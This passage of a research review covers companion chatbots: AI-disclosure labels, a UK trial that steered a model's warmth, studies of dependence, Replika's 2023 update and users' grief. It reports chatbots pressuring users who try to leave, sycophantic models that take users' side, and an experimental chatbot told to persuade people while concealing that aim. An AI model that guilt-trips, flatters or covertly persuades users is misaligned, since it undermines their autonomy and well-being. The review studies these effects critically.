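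Using the system also weakened some of the beliefs. Among participants who watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta rated language models' cognitive abilities lower than those who had not, but their ratings of emotional capacities were not significantly lower. A few bad answers may correct an inflated view of an AI's intelligence without changing the impression that it has feelings.

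A friendly label can also make people like a chatbot more without making them better judges of its advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several presentations of a chatbot on ASHAs, India's community health workers. The odds that they preferred the friend version were 7.4 times those for a neutral one. The researchers measured trust separately, by comparing how often the workers followed correct and incorrect advice. For a coaching chatbot, that comparison matters more than popularity, because a friendly name could make people follow good and bad advice more often in equal measure, which would raise their trust without improving their judgement.

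### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

A warm description can raise trust, but two large experiments in 2026 found that a plain reminder that the chatbot is AI doesn't lower it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on any measure.

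Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Neither detectably changed how sure people were that they had been in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict, though a small benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations is still possible. People felt just as understood with the warnings as without them, which may be why the flattery still influenced them.

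Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a disclosure that did reduce a chatbot's influence, though in politics rather than personal advice. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6, which was instructed to win them over with facts and to hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 when people could also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose.

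The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions gave people information that was new, specific and true, whereas the MIT team's warning described the chatbot as manipulative, and people then didn't find it so.

The equivalent for a coaching companion might be a notice that its training rewards replies users like or, if true, that it has instructions to encourage longer chats. No one has tested such a notice over months of use, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect people could grow used to theirs. The flattery experiment is also reason for caution, because its stronger banners were informative too but did little to change how people saw their own quarrels.

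In a February 2026 opinion article, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders might harm people who are already attached to a companion. They point out that users generally know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more and deepen the bond. For an isolated person, it could also worsen loneliness or, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

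The article doesn't test its argument in a trial, and neither of the 2026 experiments can settle it because both observed paid participants in a single conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when reminders should appear and when they should pause. They suspect that reminders do the least harm in less emotional conversations. Showing reminders only in those conversations would spare lonely users some distress, but it would also remove them from the conversations in which people are most likely to become attached.

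## The UK trial of relationship-seeking AI: how dependence develops

Most of the experiments on descriptions and warnings gave people one conversation with a chatbot, which is too little for attachment to grow. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied attachment over a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran two trials between April and June 2025. In one, 2,028 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, signed up to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. About 91% of those who began the daily conversations finished the month, and there was no sign that dropout differed between versions of the AI.

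The researchers studied how an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour affects people. Their definition of this behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. Here, "warm" refers to versions of the AI that did more of this, and "cold" refers to formal, impersonal versions.

### How to make one model warmer or colder

Written instructions are the usual way to change a chatbot's manner, but they are hard to adjust in even steps, and a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, which changes the calculations inside the model.

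A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer before it picks the next word. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to the manner of a reply. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes finding such a pattern by comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as flattery, with its activations when it does not. Adding the difference to the activations pushes the model towards the trait.

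Kirk and colleagues found their pattern through training. They had language models write thousands of examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one. They then adjusted a list of numbers, the vector, until adding it made Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, more likely to give the warm replies, and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The model's own settings stayed the same. In each conversation, the software made one change at a middle layer:

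steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

A dose (λ, or lambda) of +1 adds one full copy of the vector to the model, −1 subtracts one copy, and 0 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The trials used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

In a check with 297 people, ratings of the model's warmth rose steadily with the steering dose, while its replies stayed about equally coherent. The researchers also simulated users who asked the model to change its style. The steered model's warmth hardly changed at doses of 1.5 in either direction, while the warmth of models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

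Besides making the model warmer, the vector raised its score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials used milder doses, but the warm versions probably still flattered people more than the cold ones did. The trials therefore measured warmth and flattery together, whereas the experiments by Cheng and colleagues separated a friendly tone from taking the user's side.

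### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. Many people experience a milder version when they open an app that bores them. Mina likes her chatbot if she enjoys the evening sessions, and wants it if she misses them once they stop.

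To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after every conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the AI had been, on scales from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for being engaging after the first conversation, and 4 points higher after the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest came from people growing to like the cold ones.

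Participants also rated how helpful the AI was, and the warm versions had no detectable advantage at any stage (0.22 points on average). This may be the most important rating for a coach.

The main measure of wanting was a statement that participants rated every Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." The researchers call this separation distress. Separation distress was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose in every group by about two points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Over the same month, people came to feel less connected to the AI and less understood by it, also more quickly with warmer models.

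Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting the AI had begun to separate from liking it. The pattern fits, but separation distress is a weak measure of wanting. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when "finished this week" meant losing the AI for good rather than taking a break until Monday, as it had on the previous three Fridays. Feeling sad about an ending is also different from craving the next session. Participants attended well, but they were paid to come back, so their attendance doesn't settle whether they craved the sessions.

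### A moderate dose attached people most

Ratings for engagement, attachment and seeing the AI as a friend all peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1, so more warmth was not always better. The researchers compare this drop to the uncanny valley. People may enjoy a chatbot that jokes and asks about their day but be put off by one that claims to have had a childhood.

To see where ordinary chatbots fall on this scale, the team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. Kirk and colleagues describe this as closest to the dose with the greatest impact, +0.5, but it is only slightly closer to +0.5 than to the unsteered model. If the trend has continued, current models will be closer to +0.5.

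The advantage of warmth fades over time, which also matters for training because companies often rely on ratings of single conversations, where warm models look best. A company that collected ratings after a month would see a much smaller preference for warmth and might build a less warm product.

### Conversations about personal problems

The researchers also randomly assigned what people talked about. Half chose from 25 personal topics, covering health, careers and relationships. The other half chose from 25 UK policy questions, and the AI argued for the proposed policy. The personal conversations, which the researchers call "emotional", are the part of the trial closest to coaching, although they had no exercises or goals.

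The table shows how the choice of topic and the model's warmth affected average ratings, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Emotional compared with political | Warm compared with cold |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +0.55 (not significant) | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +2.08 | +5.44 |
| Helpful | −4.34 | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +3.52 | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the AI | +8.61 | +2.71 |
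| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +6.66 | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +7.50 | +5.83 |

The conversation topic affected reliance about three times as much as the model's warmth did. The difference in reliance between the emotional and political groups grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, and the difference in comfort with sharing more than doubled. With each session, the helpfulness ratings of emotional conversations fell relative to those of political ones. The emotional group relied more and more on their conversations, even though they found them less helpful than the political group found theirs.

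Part of this result comes from the survey questions, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The reliance score measured both whether participants wished to discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice that week. Someone who spent the week debating a tax with the AI brought it no problems and received little advice to act on. A high score may also be a good sign, since a coach wants clients to act on sound advice. Repetition could explain the drop in helpfulness, since a fourth conversation about the same job may bring nothing new, while a new policy question brings new facts.

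The trial also varied whether the AI could remember earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, rating its memory at 83.6 with the feature and 33.0 without it, but memory had little effect on most outcomes. Warmth also made the AI seem to remember more. Among people whose AI had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for remembering them. The small effect of memory casts doubt on the value of the memory features that companion apps charge extra for, although an app has far less to remember after a month of short chats than after a year of long ones.

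### Goodbyes and plans for the future

At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down. Participants could finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% chose to say goodbye. Those who did had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 versus 35.9), which suggests that answers to the Friday question reflected real distress.

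People were more likely to say goodbye after a month than after a single session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, the reported odds ratio of 2.02 implies that about 28% did so after one session, so a goodbye was about 1.6 times as likely after a month. Kirk and colleagues write that it was twice as likely, but that treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The comparison is also uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

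Overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, but it was also raised for the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Politeness or curiosity may explain some goodbyes as well as attachment does.

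A month with a warm version also made people rate themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Emotional conversations had a slightly larger effect, while a single session had no clear effect a month later. So using an AI companion may be part of why a person wants one. The trial did not measure whether anyone acted on these intentions.

The team also classified participants by whether their liking for the AI and their separation distress rose or fell. Both rose in the largest group, 45.2% of participants. Another 23.0% felt more distress while liking the AI less, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that one extra person would develop this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate was one in every 11 when comparing warm versions and emotional conversations with cold versions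 and political conversations.

These figures imply that the pattern appeared in roughly 25% of people with warm versions and 21% of those with cold ones. In the combined comparison, the shares were roughly 27% and 18%. Most of the people who showed the pattern would therefore have shown it with a cold, formal AI too. The classification also depended only on the direction of change, so it would include someone whose liking fell from 80 to 78 while their distress rose from 5 to 8, even though changes that small wouldn't indicate dependence.

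### No better health, but different beliefs

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questions about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection, which the researchers combined into a score for emotional health and a score for social health. Warm and cold versions led to practically the same results on both. People did feel a little better straight after talking to a warm version, but this effect faded over the month.

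People who had discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This does not mean the conversations harmed them. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no better or worse, while the political group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest an opportunity cost: the time might have done more good if spent on something else. (They put the political group's advantage at 0.09 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.25. An estimate should be near the middle of such a range, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.)

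The single-session advice trial had a similar result: talking about hobbies improved people's mood more than talking about problems did. But the evidence on health is weaker than it looks, because everyone in the month-long trial used an AI. The only comparison with people who mostly went without one is between the two trials, and people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

The effects on beliefs were larger. Participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, but warm versions moved them 14 points towards "friend". Warm versions also made AI systems in general seem 11 points more conscious and increased people's belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings by about 5 points, though a single session did not detectably change that belief. The MIT team had changed people's view of a chatbot by describing it to them. In this trial, the model's behaviour changed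 what participants thought about AI as a whole, without anyone telling them that the AI cared or felt anything.

### Dependence, or something milder?

Some accounts of the trial use stronger language than the paper does. The summary of a talk by Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, refers to "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen works at the institute that helped run the trial.

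A clinician who suspected an addiction would ask whether the person had tried and failed to stop, was neglecting work or family, or carried on despite obvious harm. The reported measures cover none of these signs. Kirk and colleagues note that people with severe dependence pursue something despite harm, and they did not find this pattern. They think displacement may be a better description, meaning that the AI takes up time that could have gone to something more useful.

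The results come closer to emotional dependence in the everyday sense, since separation distress grew and health did not improve. But showing that a need persists requires following up after people stop using the chatbot, and this trial ended when participants said goodbye to the AI. They may have missed it for an afternoon or for months. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, most people given Replika had no trouble giving it up.

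Participants in both trials also did not choose their companion, could not name it or shape its character, and talked to it for a few minutes on a schedule. People who choose a companion may be lonelier, spend hours with it and use an app designed to make them stay longer, all of which could strengthen attachment. But they can also quit in the first week if they dislike it.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

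A trial by MIT and OpenAI shows more clearly how people differ in their use of chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to daily personal topics, daily impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

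People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people, and reported more emotional dependence and compulsive use. This held after the researchers adjusted for starting scores (or, for dependence and compulsive use, scores after the first week). The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), divided participants into ten groups by total use and found the clearest changes in the groups with the heaviest use.

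But nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT heavily, so events in their lives could explain both the heavy use and the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month could have come from the holidays or the season. Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

"Heavy" use is also relative here. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. That person would only just have qualified for the survey by Manoli and colleagues, which required more than three hours a week. Dependence was low too, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion chatbot.

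One result seems to contradict the UK trial. In an MIT trial, Fang and colleagues found that people given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Both differences faded among people who used it for longer. The conflict with the UK trial may be partly due to how each trial measured dependence. The MIT questionnaire covered distress at separation and needing the chatbot, whereas the UK reliance score included acting on its advice. The MIT participants also got a set question with a natural end, such as what they were most grateful for, while the UK participants chose a subject from their own lives and could return to it. If this difference in tasks matters, a coaching exercise with a clear finish may create less attachment than an open invitation to talk about problems, though neither trial tested this directly.

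Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used the engaging voice were less dependent than those who used text. But the engaging voice also increased the time people spent, to an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If a pleasant voice keeps people talking, and long conversations increase dependence, then comparing people with equal minutes hides part of the voice's effect. According to Phang and colleagues, the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with free choice of topic, which is also the condition most like a commercial companion.

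Phang and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff, also used software to look for emotional content in real conversations from about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users almost never showed signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users showed the same number of signs or fewer, while a small group showed more. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives had caused the increase.

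### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* addresses two of the gaps in the UK trial by studying Character.AI users who had chosen their chatbots and following up a year later. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for company and told them more about themselves. People whose main purpose at the start was companionship also tended to use the chatbots more intensively later.

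This looks like the cycle that Kirk and colleagues feared, in which use increases the wish for more use. It could equally reflect people's circumstances, since someone who stays isolated for a year has a continuing reason to talk to a chatbot. The estimated links to well-being were very small, at two or three hundredths of a standard deviation for each indirect path. The researchers measured time spent with other people only at the follow-up, so they could not tell whether it had fallen after chatbot use increased or had been low all along.

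### Students who felt supported by chatbots

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a 2026 study from China, suggests that feeling supported by a chatbot can go with both less loneliness and more social anxiety. In the study, 1,200 students completed three surveys about eight weeks apart over one semester. They used general assistants such as DeepSeek, Doubao and ChatGPT for an average of 38.5 minutes a day. The surveys measured perceived support using statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for."

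In both halves of the semester, students who felt more supported by AI in one survey tended to be more socially anxious in the next, even after allowing for their earlier anxiety, loneliness and depression. More anxious students also tended to be lonelier later. In the second half, however, feeling supported by AI also directly predicted less loneliness. A student one standard deviation above average in perceived AI support scored about 0.9 points lower for loneliness, on a scale from 8 to 32. In the first half, this direct link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

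Both links can exist at once. A shy student might tell a chatbot about a bad day and feel less alone that evening, but get no practice at telling a classmate. After a semester, the classmate may seem more frightening than before. The study did not measure how often students met other people, so this is only a possible explanation. Anxious students may also find chatbots more supportive because nobody is judging them.

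There are also reasons to be cautious about the statistics. A more demanding analysis, meant to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, did not produce a stable result. The researcher recruited whole classes but had no record of which students were in which class, which may make the findings look more certain than they are. Some of the depression figures are also inconsistent. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average and spread reported for the second survey imply that about three-quarters of students passed the screening threshold, but the study reports 55%.

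If the main pattern is right, the effect of AI support depends on who else the student can turn to. AI support predicted clearly lower loneliness by the end of the semester among students who had felt well supported by family and friends at the start, but no significant change among those with little support from people. This favours the enhancement view over the compensation view, since the students who most needed a substitute for human support appeared to gain least. The study suggests that colleges encourage students to prepare with a chatbot and then take the result to a friend, teacher or counsellor. Mina, for example, could show her aunt what she plans to say to her father. No one has yet tested whether this advice reduces loneliness or anxiety.

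## Farewell messages and sudden updates: emotional pressure and loss

In the UK trial, participants' distress at parting from the AI grew over the month, and the researchers arranged the final goodbye. Users of commercial companions often say goodbye in everyday use, such as before eating or going to bed. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp searched three sets of chat logs for 60 farewell phrases, including "gtg" and "ttyl", for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They found at least one of these phrases in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish and with a companion from an earlier experiment. The share was higher in longer conversations and passed half in some of the longest. Saying goodbye to an app is optional, but it gives the software a chance to respond before the user leaves.

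### How six apps answered a goodbye

The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the authors judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

They found such pressure in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, the student well-being app, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps; including Flourish would lower it to 31%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

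About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Roughly a fifth implied that the companion would suffer, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Others hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

These figures don't show that the companies planned the messages. A developer may have instructed the model to delay departures, training may have rewarded longer chats, or the model may have imitated clingy characters in fiction. The researchers don't determine which explanation is right. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they also talked to popular characters, and some creators may have made their characters possessive. Replika's rate is more informative because Luka designs each user's single companion and had said that keeping people in the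 app was not its aim.

Flourish's result suggests that a companion can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. The comparison isn't entirely independent, though, because De Freitas has a stake in the company behind the app.

### Why people kept chatting

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The software then prompted them to send a farewell, and they received at random either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the app test. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined that they used the app and rated how likely they would be to quit it.

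| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

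All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, raising the number of messages almost sixteenfold. The increase is so large partly because people hardly wrote anything after the neutral reply. In absolute terms, the promise added fewer than four messages, of about five words each, and a minute and a half of use.

The evidence suggests that people did not stay because they were enjoying the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and one offered to come back "after 8:00 pm". Others were annoyed, especially when the companion described grabbing them, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Anger was associated with more messages and words but not with more time, which suggests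 quick retorts.

Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral goodbye. People who got the "one more thing" reply were 15 to 18 points more curious on a 100-point scale, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. The length of the chat, five or fifteen minutes, made no difference.

Time in the app therefore can't serve as a measure of benefit, because it includes time a user spends learning something, waiting to hear a secret or arguing about being allowed to go. In coaching, the extra minutes may even work against the user's goal. If Mina types that she is off to ring her father and the companion answers that it has one more thing to tell her, she may lose her nerve while she waits, and the app would record a longer session.

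How much the pressure hurts the company depends on how obvious it is. Neediness and physical restraint made people much more inclined to quit and to warn others. The "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest, had no detectable effect on either, although people recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would therefore have reason to keep it.

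These experiments were brief, and the participants were paid. They said goodbye because the software prompted them to, and they had no pressing reason to leave. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed, but they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt may matter more after a year, or someone who hears "one more thing" every night may learn to ignore it.

### Replika's change of February 2023

A company can also end or alter the relationship. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. Luka, Replika's developer, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before replied "let's change the subject". Luka had given no warning, and users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last.

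The effects of the change went beyond sex. *La inteligencia artificial que te cuida* (G. Lorca, 2025), a Spanish study of the Replika forum on Reddit, describes companions that behaved strangely or seemed to forget what users had told them. Many users cancelled their subscriptions and moved to other apps. Some blamed Kuyda personally, in misogynistic terms. Others wrote that the change reminded them of being rejected or abandoned by people earlier in their lives.

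The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* reports on a study of users in romantic relationships with their chatbots. Almost all respondents said the ban had harmed their well-being and their bond with the companion. One compared it to hearing a loved one say "let's just be friends" while behaving like someone else. Elsewhere, users called their companions "lobotomized".

On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Luka let only users who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, including the role-play.

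### What researchers measured

The most detailed study of the episode is *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024). They used software to classify 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 after it, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321. The researchers found no comparable shift in mood at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the change almost certainly caused the outcry.

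The evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" increased from 4 to 63, still fewer than one in 150 of the later posts. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles. The researchers did not follow individual users, and those who were content with the change, or barely noticed it, had little reason to post. The study shows that some Replika users suffered, but it can't show what share.

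The same team asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. They expected to mourn Replika (64 on a 100-point scale) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite game character (55) or brand (47). They expected losing a favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika, so the difference was in grief. Luka's chief executive had helped recruit the participants through the company's official channels, which probably attracted devoted users.

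Users' attachment to companion chatbots made faults painful well before 2023. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, examined 14,081 Reddit posts and comments about Replika's errors from 2017 to the end of 2020. Half contained language of intimacy, such as "relationship" or "best friend". This measure is broad, since it includes any post with the words "I love", which may refer to the app or a new feature. But it suggests that users did not need a modern language model to become attached.

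### Grief after updates and shutdowns

Research on such losses is still limited. For their systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) screened 977 papers and found only 14 that qualified. The studies linked updates, content filters and shutdowns to distress at separation, depressive symptoms and isolation. Users spoke of death and even murder. Some also experienced disenfranchised grief, grief that other people don't accept as legitimate, which can leave the mourner with nobody to talk to.

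The review interprets these findings cautiously. The studies found associations, mostly in interviews, surveys and online posts, and the reports of severe distress came largely from users' own accounts rather than clinical assessments. The review also covered only open-access papers. However, some users regained control over their chatbot use, and some spent more time with people.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 to compare them across companies. These ranged from new message limits to the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Nineteen of the disruptions had enough Reddit data to analyse, and the analysis used 7.1 million posts and comments. After an average disruption, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by 10%. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 11%, though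 that estimate was also compatible with no change.

Both figures need careful interpretation. The researchers counted an event only if users had lost access altogether or it had provoked a documented negative reaction, and the second criterion favours finding distress. Their software detects suicidal language from word patterns, so it may flag a user who writes that a companion has died and that life feels empty without her, even if the user is not in danger.

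Fear of such a change may trouble users even while the companion is working well. The Kommersant FM column *«Близость по запросу»* ("Intimacy on demand"; Kuletskaya, November 2026) describes a study in *Psychology & Marketing* in which researchers analysed more than 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and surveyed 600 American users. The more caring and responsive users found the companion, the higher they rated their own well-being, but the more they worried that they couldn't control the relationship. The column doesn't name the researchers or the article, or give the strength of either link. As Kuletskaya describes them, the findings are correlations, and happier people may simply find their companions more caring.

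The worry is realistic, because the company does control the relationship.

### When a coach changes overnight

Suppose an update to Mina's companion adds a filter that classifies her role-played father's shouting as abuse and stops the rehearsal. She keeps whatever skill she has gained. But she may no longer be able to open the chat that lists her father's likely objections, and she may not want to practise with a character that now sounds like a stranger. The woman who planned her trips outdoors with a Replika "mentor" had more at stake, because texting it was part of the plan. None of these studies measured whether users kept their new habits after an update.

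However, companies can't promise never to change a companion. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected, 15 were for safety or compliance, although that category also includes copyright claims and app-store rules. Some changes are too urgent to announce a month ahead. For example, Replika needed an immediate fix when it replied that it would support a simulated user's plan to eat nothing the next day.

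Making a coach more honest can also feel like a loss. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine different updates. Even an improvement in language understanding alone raised expected mourning slightly, from 14 to 21 points out of 100. Expected mourning reached 40 when the improvement also let the companion love hundreds of other users. A less flattering model might well seem colder, and the team tested a change to a colder companion in another experiment.

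In that experiment, 320 users imagined an update that made their companion reject and avoid them. Letting them go back to the old version lowered average expected mourning from 51 points to 39. When the companion had not changed, the same option raised expected mourning somewhat, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Nobody in the experiment actually lost a companion. Letting users return to an old version would also bring back any danger it posed.

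### Notice, records and gradual change

Some experimental evidence supports giving users advance notice. Kim and colleagues, as summarised by Do and colleagues, found that warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. In the Reddit data, poor communication was linked to a less favourable trend in depressive language over the next two weeks, but not to a larger immediate reaction. Twenty of the 30 disruptions came without adequate notice.

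Practical help may matter more. Do and colleagues counted any concrete measure as transition support, including exported conversations, temporary access to an old model, refunds and farewell interactions. Loneliness in users' posts rose more after disruptions without any such support. But only eight of the 30 events had such support, so the comparison rests on few cases and can't show which measure helped.

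Companies vary widely in how they treat users when they end or change a service. Soulmate gave about a week's notice but no qualifying support. Inflection let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations when the company turned to business customers. When Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, ran out of money, it released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working.

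Exports could also prolong the loss. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed around 800 Reddit posts about endings. People who thought they could recover a companion often tried repeatedly, feeding old conversations into new systems. One user kept archives for this purpose and knew that each time "she will glitch, and die again". For coaching, a short record of goals, exercises and what had worked might be more useful than thousands of messages. Mina could take that record to another app, a counsellor or her aunt.

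There is less evidence for gradual change, and no experiment seems to have compared it with a sudden change to a companion. Do and colleagues suggest changing only what is necessary and offering temporary access to the old model where possible. For example, Luka could have tried to restrict sexual content while preserving each companion's memory and manner. Character.AI restricted under-18s in stages in 2025, first to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then to none, but some still found the loss very distressing.

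### Planning for the end

Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further and propose companions that prepare users to leave. Their prototypes use a cloud as the companion because people expect clouds to disperse. After a shy user has reached out to a friend, the app invites them to consider ending their relationship with the companion. It then reviews the skills they have practised and says these "leave with you, not with me".

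The idea came partly from people who had chosen to end their relationship with a companion. One user credited a companion with giving them the confidence to come out as transgender, then left it to live fully offline. The researchers found that people who chose to leave seemed better able to move on than those who had lost a companion to an update. That may be because they were ready to go. However, the paper's summary table lists getting stuck trying to repair the relationship as a common response to chosen endings, which fits poorly with this conclusion.

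The team presents the prototypes as a starting point for discussion, not as a proven treatment. A trial could randomly assign people finishing a coaching programme to a planned ending or to continued access, then check three months later whether they still used what they had practised. It should also record how many found the invitation to leave hurtful, since a lonely user might take it as another rejection.

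## Regulators and companion apps: Replika's cases and the new laws

The order that preceded Replika's sudden change in February 2023 concerned personal data and applied only in Italy. The president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed the order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), on 2 February under an emergency procedure, after journalists tested the app and reported risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It took effect immediately, but it did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play or alter companions in other countries. Luka chose to do both, and later listed its limits on sexual conversations among its responses to the order.

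### The Italian case against Luka

At the time, users had to give a name, an email address and a gender to open an account, but not their age. Replika did not block people who said they were minors. The main app stores rated the app for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service allowed teenagers to join from age 13 with a parent's permission.

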